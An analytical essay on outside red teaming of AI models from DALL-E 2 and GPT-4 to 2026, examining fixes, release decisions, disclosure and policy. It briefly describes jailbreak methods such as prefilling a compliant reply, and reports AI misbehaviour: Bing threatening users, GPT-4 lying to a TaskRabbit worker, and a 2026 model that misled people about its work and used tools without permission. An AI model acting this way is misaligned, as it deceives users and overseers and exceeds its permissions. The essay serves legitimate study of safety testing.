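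OpenAI credited early users of the preview with flagging the biased images that informed this change. The outside testers had reported the same kind of bias before the preview started, so it is unclear how much each group contributed. The users may have added more reports, which make it harder to put off fixing a known problem.

OpenAI had no problem-free alternative to the testers' advice to leave out faces, drastic as that advice looks. Vox reports that when OpenAI's researchers filtered sexual images out of the training data, partly to protect women, the model produced fewer images of women overall.

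OpenAI soon relaxed the limits on access. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that up to 1,000 people a week would join from the waiting list, and a beta followed in July. OpenAI said it had improved its filters and gained confidence in its safeguards. By then it was promoting more diverse pictures of people, although testers had suggested having no faces at all. The advice to start with trusted users had delayed the release by about three months, and the preview gave OpenAI time to work on the bias.

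OpenAI still uses this kind of cautious rollout. The *Sora 2 System Card*, on the video generator OpenAI released in September 2025, describes an initial release by invitation, with restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people. The testers of 2022 may have influenced this approach, or OpenAI may simply have found that it works.

### GPT-4 with vision

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) contains the clearest case of testers' examples changing a model. The testers showed GPT-4 photographs of people and asked questions that a photograph can't answer. When they made an early version choose between options and explain its choice, it often produced stereotypes. When a tester asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about her weight and body positivity.

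OpenAI calls such answers ungrounded inferences. It took examples from the red teaming, had people review them, and trained the model to refuse requests like "What is this person's personality type?" After this training, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI names no other source for these training examples, so the outside testers' contribution to the improvement is unusually clear.

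To train the model to refuse requests for illegal advice, OpenAI took text prompts it already had and replaced the most harmful phrases with pictures, such as a knife in place of the word "kill". After this training, the model refused 97.2% of such requests. Comparing this rate with the one for guesses about strangers in photographs doesn't show that testers' examples work better than OpenAI's own, because the tasks differ. Declining to make those guesses is probably easier to learn than recognising every form of illegal request.

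The 100% figure also needs some caution because OpenAI doesn't give the number of test prompts. If there were only 100, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. It also doesn't say how closely the test prompts resembled the training examples, or how often the model had refused before. The refusals improved less in style than in frequency. The share that were suitably short rose from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences, and from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice.

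Other findings led to partial fixes or none. The model usually refused when testers named a well-known hate group, but less familiar names or symbols could avoid a refusal. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hateful figure when shown a picture of one. OpenAI added refusals for some of the obviously harmful cases "but not all". When testers showed the model several American state flags and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI left this problem for future versions.

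Medically trained testers found that the model interpreted scans inconsistently and could confuse a patient's left and right sides. OpenAI responded by declaring the model unfit for any medical purpose. The warning was honest, but it relies on users to heed it. OpenAI had reason to doubt that they would, because some of the more than a thousand early users in its trial had already asked about diagnosis, treatment and medication.

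OpenAI deliberately made its fix for ungrounded inferences broad, and called it conservative. The fix also made the model refuse requests to identify people or to state their age or race. This was a drawback for another group of outsiders, the nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people who tried the model from March 2023 through Be My Eyes, an app that describes their surroundings. They repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of relatives and people they met, which is information sighted people get by looking. OpenAI said it was working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

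## Who could delay or stop a release

The companies went on to release every product they fixed after outside testing. A harder test of a safety exercise is whether it can keep a product off the market. Feffer and colleagues report that each of the six exercises they examined found risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

One suggested explanation is that a team inside the company may never recommend anything as drastic as blocking a release, because it has conflicting interests. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to make it happen. If this is right, better testers would not help much, because those willing to recommend blocking a release would still lack the authority to do it.

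### How much six releases prove

The release of all six models shows that the tests were ineffective only if at least one model should have been held back. Suppose a strict and independent gatekeeper would refuse one model in five. The chance of it approving six in a row would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the record would not be very surprising. If half of all models deserved refusal, the chance would be 0.5⁶, or less than 2%, and six approvals would be strong evidence that no such gatekeeper existed. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

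Also, only three of the six cases, Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2, tested a product that was about to launch. The DEF CON competition was not tied to a particular launch. DeepMind's Gopher and the models in the crowdworker study behind one of the two Anthropic cases were research models. The same strict gatekeeper would approve three models in a row about half the time.

Refusals to release a model would also be hard to find in a survey of public reports, because a company that quietly drops a model after bad results has little reason to report it.

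Whether a model was released is a crude measure of red teaming's influence. The testers of DALL-E 2 persuaded OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted users. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and went on sale seven months later, and Feffer and colleagues mention two cases in which red teaming went on for six or seven months before release. Testing can therefore add months to the time before release, although months already scheduled are different from a delay caused by a bad result.

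Feffer and colleagues' explanation of who holds the power is still plausible, but the six cases can't confirm it because outsiders rarely learn what the testers recommended. If an internal team had urged its managers to cancel a launch and been overruled, the public record might look the same. Feffer and colleagues propose mixed teams of insiders and outsiders, with some mechanism for disclosing what the teams recommend and what the company then does, which would at least provide the missing evidence.

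### Bing

Of the six cases, Bing Chat is probably the best example of a launch that testing should have delayed. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited number of users in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some of them and declared its love to at least one. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations but kept the product running. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had already been running on it.

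Members of the public were therefore using some version of GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI did its internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch on 10 March. It was not necessarily a version that OpenAI's outside experts had tested. An expert who wanted to influence the public's first access to GPT-4, which came before the March launch, would have needed to influence Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

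Microsoft did several rounds of its own red teaming. Feffer and colleagues note that some of the early work called red teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what the underlying model could do, rather than an attempt to break it. That is a sensible start, but it is unlikely to reveal how a chatbot behaves after two hours of strange conversation. The episode is a fairly good argument for a longer delay but a weak one for cancellation, since Microsoft could limit the problem with a simple change to the product.

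### One tester asks about the conditions for release

Nathan Labenz, the GPT-4 tester whose phishing prompt kept working, has described what happened when he asked OpenAI what conditions would have to be met before it released the model. He did so in his November 2023 essay and at greater length in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. This is one participant's account, given a year after the events.

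Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer, and in August 2022 OpenAI gave it a preview of the model. Labenz thought the model was so far ahead of anything the public had seen that he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. OpenAI invited him to the red team, which he joined without pay. The team had about 30 participants, but by his estimate only half were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave the testers little direction or feedback, told them not to run benchmarks, and showed them three or four versions of the model in two months.

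OpenAI's figure of more than 50 experts doesn't necessarily contradict his. He left in the autumn of 2022, and OpenAI may have recruited others before the launch.

He was alarmed by how far the model's abilities exceeded OpenAI's control over it. The first version he tested would do anything he asked. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it eventually suggested assassinating leaders of the field, and gave names and reasons. The later "safety" version refused to answer his question about mass killing when he asked it directly, but answered when he wrote the first few words of a compliant reply for it. He says that OpenAI's staff could not reproduce this at first, although almost every simple trick he tried had worked.

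Labenz then asked whether OpenAI had set preconditions for the release, and what it would do if it could not control later, more powerful models. In the interview, he recalls staff saying that they would not release the model as it was, had no fixed timeline, and had a plan for its successors. They would not tell him the plan or the preconditions.

Their silence doesn't show that OpenAI had no preconditions. But if it had any, at least one of its most active testers didn't know them, and so couldn't report that the model had failed to meet them.

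Labenz told the staff that he was uncomfortable with his position and felt he had to inform someone else. By his account, they neither encouraged him nor told him not to. He consulted a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to go to OpenAI's board rather than the press. This was reasonable advice, since the board governed the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive, as it did a year later. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz remembers hearing that the member could surely get access if they wanted it, but he says he has recalled the conversation so often that the memory may have changed.

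The board member promised to look into Labenz's concerns, but another tester had told OpenAI about his conversations. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more of them. OpenAI's red-team staff called him by video and removed him from the project for talking to people outside the company. The board member then wrote that they had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

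OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, because Labenz had discussed an unreleased product with people who were not supposed to know about it. A company can't easily keep secrets if each tester decides whom to consult. Still, by his account, OpenAI had refused to answer his questions and then removed him for seeking advice elsewhere. The board member apparently accepted the staff's opinion of Labenz, even though he had come to complain about their project. A board would struggle to stop a release if it heard about problems only from the managers it oversees.

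### How far to trust his account

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4, because he expected the good to outweigh the bad by a wide margin. He thought the model was too weak, even without safeguards, to help anyone cause a catastrophe. His warning was about the next generation. The tester OpenAI removed was therefore not trying to stop the launch, and his judgement is some evidence that refusing to release GPT-4 was not warranted.

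He also came to think much better of OpenAI. He took its launch of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 as a sign that it was trying out its safeguards on a weaker model first. He later praised its research with Microsoft on what GPT-4 could do, and its promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control much more capable systems. He was also pleased when it joined other developers in committing to independent testing, which he had argued for in his red-team report. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he called OpenAI's effort "certainly not negligent", but added that a reasonable effort is not necessarily adequate. He said he had seen only a narrow part of that effort, very early on.

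Labenz had reasons to criticize OpenAI and reasons to be kind to it. OpenAI had thrown him out, and he published while people were trying to understand why the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Labenz thought his story might help to explain the dismissal, though the host of the podcast pointed out that nearly everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific disagreement over safety. His reason to be kind was commercial. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website as a customer, and Labenz admits that he had worried about damaging the relationship.

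OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the essay. Labenz reports that OpenAI staff told him privately they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

Many of the testers Murgia interviewed were more favourable and said OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment. They and Labenz may both have been right about what they saw. Someone who spends 20 hours testing for toxic language can tell whether the company listens and whether the model improves, but will find it much harder to judge whether the whole project is good enough. Labenz, who worked on it full time for two months, was mostly asking about the whole project.

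Some other testers held views closer to his. The Federation of American Scientists article *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes the Alignment Research Center as calling its own testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". It also quotes another tester, Aviv Ovadya, who had concluded that red teaming alone is not enough. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Murgia that much more robust evaluations were needed before AI could "wield the power of the internet". He was talking about plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services for tasks such as booking a trip. OpenAI introduced them within about a month of launching GPT-4 and said it had tested them first.

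Pre-release testers are also limited in what they can stop because they may approve of the model on its own but object to plug-ins the company connects to it later. Murgia does not report any tester asking OpenAI to withhold GPT-4 itself.

### A forecast about waiting longer

A forecast was the outside advice that came closest to recommending a delay. OpenAI was worried that launching GPT-4 would encourage other developers to race, which would lower safety standards. It called this acceleration risk and gave it as one reason for its six months of safety work before the launch. According to the system card, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration,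 and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI did not wait another six months. The forecasters had estimated one effect of a delay without recommending whether to delay. That decision also depended on what users would lose from a delay, what OpenAI hoped to learn from real use, and the chance that a rival would launch first and less carefully. OpenAI could have fully accepted the forecast and still launched in March, so the launch does not show that it ignored expert advice.

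The forecast is also uncertain. OpenAI called its methods for forecasting acceleration experimental, and nobody can observe what would have happened if GPT-4 had come out in September 2023 instead.

OpenAI is more open to criticism for not explaining its choice. It did address publicity, saying recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement achieves little when a new ability is easy to use. Its only explanation of the timing was that the launch balanced reducing risk against useful applications and learning from deployment. It didn't explain why six more months would have upset that balance.

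In the same passage, OpenAI quotes a promise from its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if the rival comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work) before OpenAI does. Few companies have published a condition for holding back, but this one depends on a rival's progress, so no red-teaming result could trigger it.

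### The model OpenAI held back in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. None of the six exercises had led to a cancelled launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI made the decision because of what internal tests had shown. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had not reached the level the company required for staying within its limits and permissions. She said it had tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to mislead people about what it had and hadn't done.

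This shows that insiders are sometimes willing to block a release. It is also some evidence that not all of OpenAI's testing was for show.

The cancellation is very weak evidence about whether outsiders can delay or stop a release, because the tests were internal. Outsiders had found a related problem in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra is nevertheless on the market. The two cases are not a fair comparison, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra respected more restrictions than its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse on some measures.

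OpenAI also had less to lose by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have had by holding back GPT-4. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models the week before the news broke, so it had other new products to sell. It can still use the underlying model as a basis for further training, so the decision falls between a cancellation and a delay. A company can also set a "required level", or decide how strictly to apply it, after seeing the results, so such a level may be less binding than it sounds.

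Internal gatekeepers also depend on the management they may need to overrule. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders in the main risk areas all report to Jain. Even by OpenAI's account, managers decide how the team is organized and who leads it, and whether the next bad result stops a launch depends on those decisions.

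### What outside evaluators can do now

Outsiders have gained a good deal of access since 2023. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began on 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments.

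While part of the Alignment Research Center, METR tested GPT-4 without access to the final version. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

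Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These rights would let METR examine and speak, but not block a release. They could still delay one, because Anthropic's managers would have more to lose by launching despite a serious warning if they knew METR would make it public. Labenz had no such rights in 2022, when his only option was to speak privately with a board member. But publicity would deter a launch only if customers, investors or governments reacted to it, and a risk assessment published months after a launch would come too late to stop it.

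OpenAI moved more slowly, signing agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Contact between insiders and outsiders also remains risky for the people involved. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If the two are right, their case resembles Labenz's, except that they worked inside the company. OpenAI disputes their account, and any company with secrets has rules like the ones it says they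 broke.

The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary, even though the main American developers signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to external auditors. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such business has much the same conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues describe in internal teams, but lacks a manager's authority to hold back a release.

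By late November 2026, neither company had announced an arrangement under which an outside evaluator could stop a launch. A veto would not clearly be an improvement while the companies choose who holds it, because they could choose someone unlikely to use it. Labenz proposed more modest measures. He wanted the government to ensure that companies can't cut testers off for reporting concerns. He also suggested that developers of the very largest models should have to allow continuous public red teaming during training. People outside the company would then know about a dangerous model before it had a launch date, when it would be easiest to stop.

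## What was published, and how the tests were used in public argument

Outside testers couldn't stop a release, but a full public account of their work would have let customers, journalists and regulators judge it for themselves. The accounts developers published in 2022 and 2023 were incomplete, some much more so than others.

### What a reader could check

Feffer and colleagues found specific examples of harmful output in the public record for only three of the six exercises they reviewed. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from its crowdworker study so that others could test their own models with them. OpenAI published some examples for GPT-4, and DeepMind published some for Gopher, but neither released the full set. None of the six public accounts gave the full cost of the exercise.

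Comparing two of the exercises shows how much the accounts varied.

| What a reader would need | GPT-4 expert testing (OpenAI) | Crowdworker study (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Early versions and "precursors" of GPT-4-launch | Three sizes of model, four versions of each |
| Testers | 41 of more than 50 named, thirteen fields listed | 324 crowdworkers, 115 of whom answered a demographic survey |
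| Time | Not given | At least two tasks an hour, by the researchers' estimate |
| Pay | Not given | $7.50 to $9.50 per task for most workers |
| Prompts and answers | Selected examples | All 38,961 attacks |
| Known gaps | Some, such as languages other than English | Some, such as malicious code |

OpenAI left out the testers' hours and pay, and readers know roughly what they were only because a Financial Times journalist asked the testers.

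Anthropic's figures are incomplete too, but readers can use them to estimate what the workers were paid. At five conversations per task, 38,961 attacks come to about 7,800 tasks, so the workers earned very roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in total, or less than $2 per attack. The estimate leaves out staff time, computing and the platform's fees, but it would still help another organisation decide whether it could afford a similar study. Feffer and colleagues point out that if the undisclosed costs are very high, companies may be the only ones able to do this kind of testing.

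OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that its examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns, and that one example could not show the range of ways a problem might appear. This selection matters little for the failures, because one set of bomb-making instructions proves that the model can produce them. It matters more for the refusals printed alongside them, because OpenAI could have filled the system card with genuine refusals even if GPT-4-launch had refused only 600 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Readers could rule this out from the examples only if they knew how many prompts OpenAI tried, how it chose the ones it printed, and how often it ran each.

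Missing details also make disagreements hard to settle. Gillespie and colleagues write that the experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity. OpenAI lists these as two of thirteen fields but doesn't say how many people worked in each, so checking this would mean looking up the 41 named testers one by one.

The public competition at DEF CON was much more open, but its numbers are still confusing. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, an October 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, reports more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 challenges, or more than 21,000 in total. The organisers later reported 2,702 submissions and about 17,000 conversations. The two accounts probably define "submission" differently.

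Feffer and colleagues recommend that every report include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same model. For GPT-4, OpenAI did fairly well at reporting fixes and other evaluations, but badly at reporting resources and whether the exercise met its goals. In 2024, OpenAI gave more detail about GPT-4o, such as the kinds of prompt the model accepted in the final phase and how testers accessed it, but again left out the testers' hours and pay.

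### What secrecy can justify

Some findings should stay secret, because publishing a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help others do the same. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard. They recommend strictly controlling access and using responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling anyone else. Anthropic was piloting a responsible disclosure process for its national-security findings in 2023, though Feffer and colleagues assumed it had not yet disclosed anything that way.

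In software security, this kind of secrecy often has a time limit. Feffer and colleagues describe how Nasr and other researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI, and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after the paper was published, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack. Feffer and colleagues call this a rare exception, because most of the flaws researchers had reported in such models persisted. The case suggests that a publication date can get a developer's attention, an advantage testers lose if they promise to stay silent indefinitely.

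The reasons for secrecy don't apply to hours, costs or untested areas. A company could report, without helping anyone make a weapon, that two biologists each spent 30 hours testing a model, that it paid them $6,000, and that nobody tested the model in Arabic. Feffer and colleagues consider costs relatively low-risk to release. They also want reports to identify any significant risk areas that testers knowingly left untested, so that users can tell whether the testing is relevant to them.

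A list of untested areas is more useful to a hospital or school considering a model than to an attacker. An attacker can try Arabic in five minutes without reading a system card, while the hospital or school will find it much harder to test the model itself. A company might still object, with some justification, that the list would help attackers choose where to start, since safeguards can be weaker in less common languages. OpenAI evidently thought this risk acceptable in at least one case, because it disclosed that it had tested GPT-4's mitigations mostly in English.

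Feffer and colleagues accept that publishing every prompt and answer could overwhelm readers. That is a good reason to publish a short summary of what the tests covered, which most of these accounts lacked.

### What testers were free to say

Little is public about the confidentiality terms for outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's instructions, interfaces and reporting formats in some detail, but they don't say what testers must keep secret or for how long. Gillespie and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements only for employees who do red teaming, and say these may prevent them from raising concerns publicly.

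OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz as a GPT-4 tester for discussing the unreleased model with outsiders, so it clearly expected confidentiality before the launch. Within about a month of the launch, fourteen testers had talked to the Financial Times, and some described alarming results. Any agreement they had signed therefore didn't stop them from discussing their findings in general terms once the model was public. It is much less clear whether they could have published their prompts or revealed a hazard that OpenAI had left out of the system card.

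This uncertainty makes the testers' silence hard to interpret. If nobody on a team of 50 publicly objects to a launch, the testers may all approve, may have seen only a small part of the model, or may have promised not to comment. A developer could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing its standard agreement.

Testers who hope to be chosen again also have reasons outside their contracts to keep their criticism polite. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies compensate outside experts with "clout", free use of their models, job opportunities or bragging rights. That is too sweeping for GPT-4, since most of the testers who spoke to the Financial Times earned about $100 an hour. Ahmad and colleagues say that early access can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

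### Red teaming in American policy

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to carry out internal and external red teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that officials acknowledged some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised. It was, however, the first time all of them had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

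The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. The commitments therefore did not oblige anyone to test products already on sale. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted the frontier limit in its comments on the commitments.

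The July commitments also left out new models that were weaker than the best existing ones. If a company well behind OpenAI built a model far more capable than anything it had sold before, but still weaker than GPT-4, the commitments would not require any red teaming. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), dealt with this by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one. Both versions were to stay in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

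On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined the practice as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. Under the definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the testing.

Because the definition says only "often" and "most often", a few employees could probably meet it in a week with a spreadsheet, without involving any outsiders or writing a threat model. Feffer and colleagues, who ask whether red teaming is "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes", complain that the definition doesn't settle which risks red teaming can catch, who should take part, what resources they need or how they should report the results.

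The order defined the term and, as Gillespie and colleagues describe it, also required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for such testing. In principle, sharing results with officials was a better check than publishing a system card, because officials can see details that shouldn't be made public, but a duty to share a bad result doesn't by itself delay a model's release.

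President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Europe's AI Act had already introduced a related requirement, which, according to Singh and colleagues, obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

Gillespie and colleagues worry that the changed political climate in the United States may discourage "performances of responsibility", leaving the public knowing even less about red teaming. They say most of what the public did know came from the companies' promotional material. If that is right, an end to the publicity may also deprive its critics of information.

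### Different complaints from different critics

Friedler and colleagues mainly criticise the limits of red teaming. They think it works when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw, such as a model revealing a hidden credit card number. It works badly for a disputed idea such as fairness, and it fails when an organisation treats it as "a seal of approval", because it only assesses a system on the tests people actually ran. They still say that red teaming can find and help to fix vulnerabilities if done well, and they recommend combining it with external audits, impact assessments and public consultation.

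Friedler and colleagues recommend defining flaws clearly, but they also value red teaming for uncovering "unknown unknowns", and it is hard to do both. They write that the DEF CON organisers ruled out finding any unknown unknowns by fixing their 21 challenges in advance. Some participants thought the event didn't count as red teaming for this reason.

Singh and colleagues, in their 2025 report for the same institute, are more concerned with power. They object that public events let people evaluate a system only after a company has built it and made the big decisions about it. They ask whether the organisers see the public as something to protect or as a resource to use, though they also credit the events with teaching people how these models fail. Better testing would not answer this objection, because even if the DEF CON volunteers had found every flaw in all eight models, they would still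 have had no say in whether anyone should build them.

Their report draws on interviews and observation of three public events, so it is better evidence of how practitioners see red teaming than of how well it works inside companies. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf worked on both publications, so it is unsurprising that the two largely agree.

Gillespie and colleagues come closest to charging that red teaming is a reputational exercise. As an example of the publicity, they cite OpenAI's launch page for its video generator, Sora, which featured red teaming prominently in early 2024. They compare the present secrecy to the early years of social media, when platforms decided in private what counted as harmful content and later suffered politically for it. But their paper is an essay with no new empirical research. They also attribute the phrase "security theater" to other people and never say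 whether they agree with it.

### What "security theater" referred to

The phrase "security theater" is older than the debate about AI, and Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier source for it, but their use of it could easily be quoted as a verdict on every exercise. They wrote that gestures towards red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater". In the same sentence they allow that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, and they limit the criticism to red teaming as the public literature defines it. Elsewhere they say they don't mean to imply that existing evaluations are useless, and that they consider them necessary but perhaps insufficient.

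The paper therefore does not prove that the GPT-4 testing was security theatre. Its criticism would apply much better to a minister who told parliament that a model must be safe because experts had red-teamed it.

They also make harsher remarks, saying that public discussion of red teaming "serves more to assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to offer a concrete solution. They warn that vague follow-up and poor reporting could reduce red teaming to "an approval-stamping process". These remarks are about public debate and what could happen, so neither is a finding that any of the six companies tested for show.

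OpenAI did not claim that red teaming was a cure for everything. In the GPT-4 system card, it disclaimed completeness and said it wanted to avoid "false assurances". In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI went further and wrote that red teaming "is not a panacea", agreeing with critics Feffer and colleagues, whom they cited in support.

Feffer and colleagues could answer that few readers reach the disclaimers. They argue that red teaming is more subjective and exploratory than people outside the field may realise, and that its prominence in executive orders and official frameworks suggests a misunderstanding. That seems right, but the verdict is then mostly about how policymakers and the public understand the tests.

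### What companies told the standards institute

In December 2023, NIST asked the public how it should carry out its work under the order. Feffer and colleagues read the comments on red teaming and on standards for AI development. Individuals and civil society groups sent the most comments. Many individuals were angry about the use of artists' work to train models, and some smaller companies used their comments to promote their products.

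Companies and civil society groups complained that the term "red teaming" was vague. Google wrote that people often use it as a "catch-all", and called this "confusing and potentially counter-productive". OpenAI and Mozilla, among others, wanted NIST to distinguish between testing a model and testing the whole system around it. OpenAI said it would test ChatGPT again after changing the interface, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

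Google, Intel, Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety disagreed about the role of outsiders in red teaming. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and didn't explain how to assess feasibility. It also argued that companies need not publish many of the flaws they find unless users have to act or an attacker has already exploited the flaws to harm users. Intel wanted to start with technical experts and bring in specialists from other fields as needed. Mozilla stressed independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety wanted red teams to represent the people expected to use the system.

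Feffer and colleagues conclude that many technology companies were reluctant and "deflected their responsibilities". This is a little harsh, because Google was partly asking for the rules that already apply in cybersecurity, and giving outsiders access to an unreleased model carries risks. Feffer and colleagues also illustrate the disagreement with a few quotations and don't count how many companies took each position.

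Large companies' reluctance to accept a rule requiring external red teaming is some evidence that it is more than cheap advertising, since they would have little reason to resist the rule if it were only that. But their comments fit at least as well with another explanation, that a company can enjoy the credit for a voluntary test, where it chooses the testers and the scope, and still dislike a compulsory one where somebody else chooses.

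### Use and motive

There is plenty of evidence that developers used red teaming for their reputations. OpenAI mentioned it on a launch page, and seven companies offered it to the White House as a safety commitment. Ahmad and colleagues openly list public trust and the legitimacy of risk assessments among its benefits, along with finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, improving existing safety measurements and creating new ones. They also say that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". This benefit is only partly reputational, because reducing a real conflict also makes the assessment better.

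A company would mention its testing at launch whether it tested only to make its model safer or only for show, so none of this shows that reputation was the motive. Choices that would help one of these aims at the expense of the other are better evidence of motive.

OpenAI's choices about what to publish offer some support for both views of its red teaming. It published material that a purely reassuring document would have left out, including GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker and the admission that "many risks still remain", though the TaskRabbit story also made the model look clever. But it withheld the testers' hours and pay, which are harmless to publish and would have made the exercise look small. Embarrassment would explain that, but so would habit, since none of the six exercises came with a full account of its costs. Internal messages about why OpenAI left those figures out would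 be much better evidence of its motives than anything in a system card.
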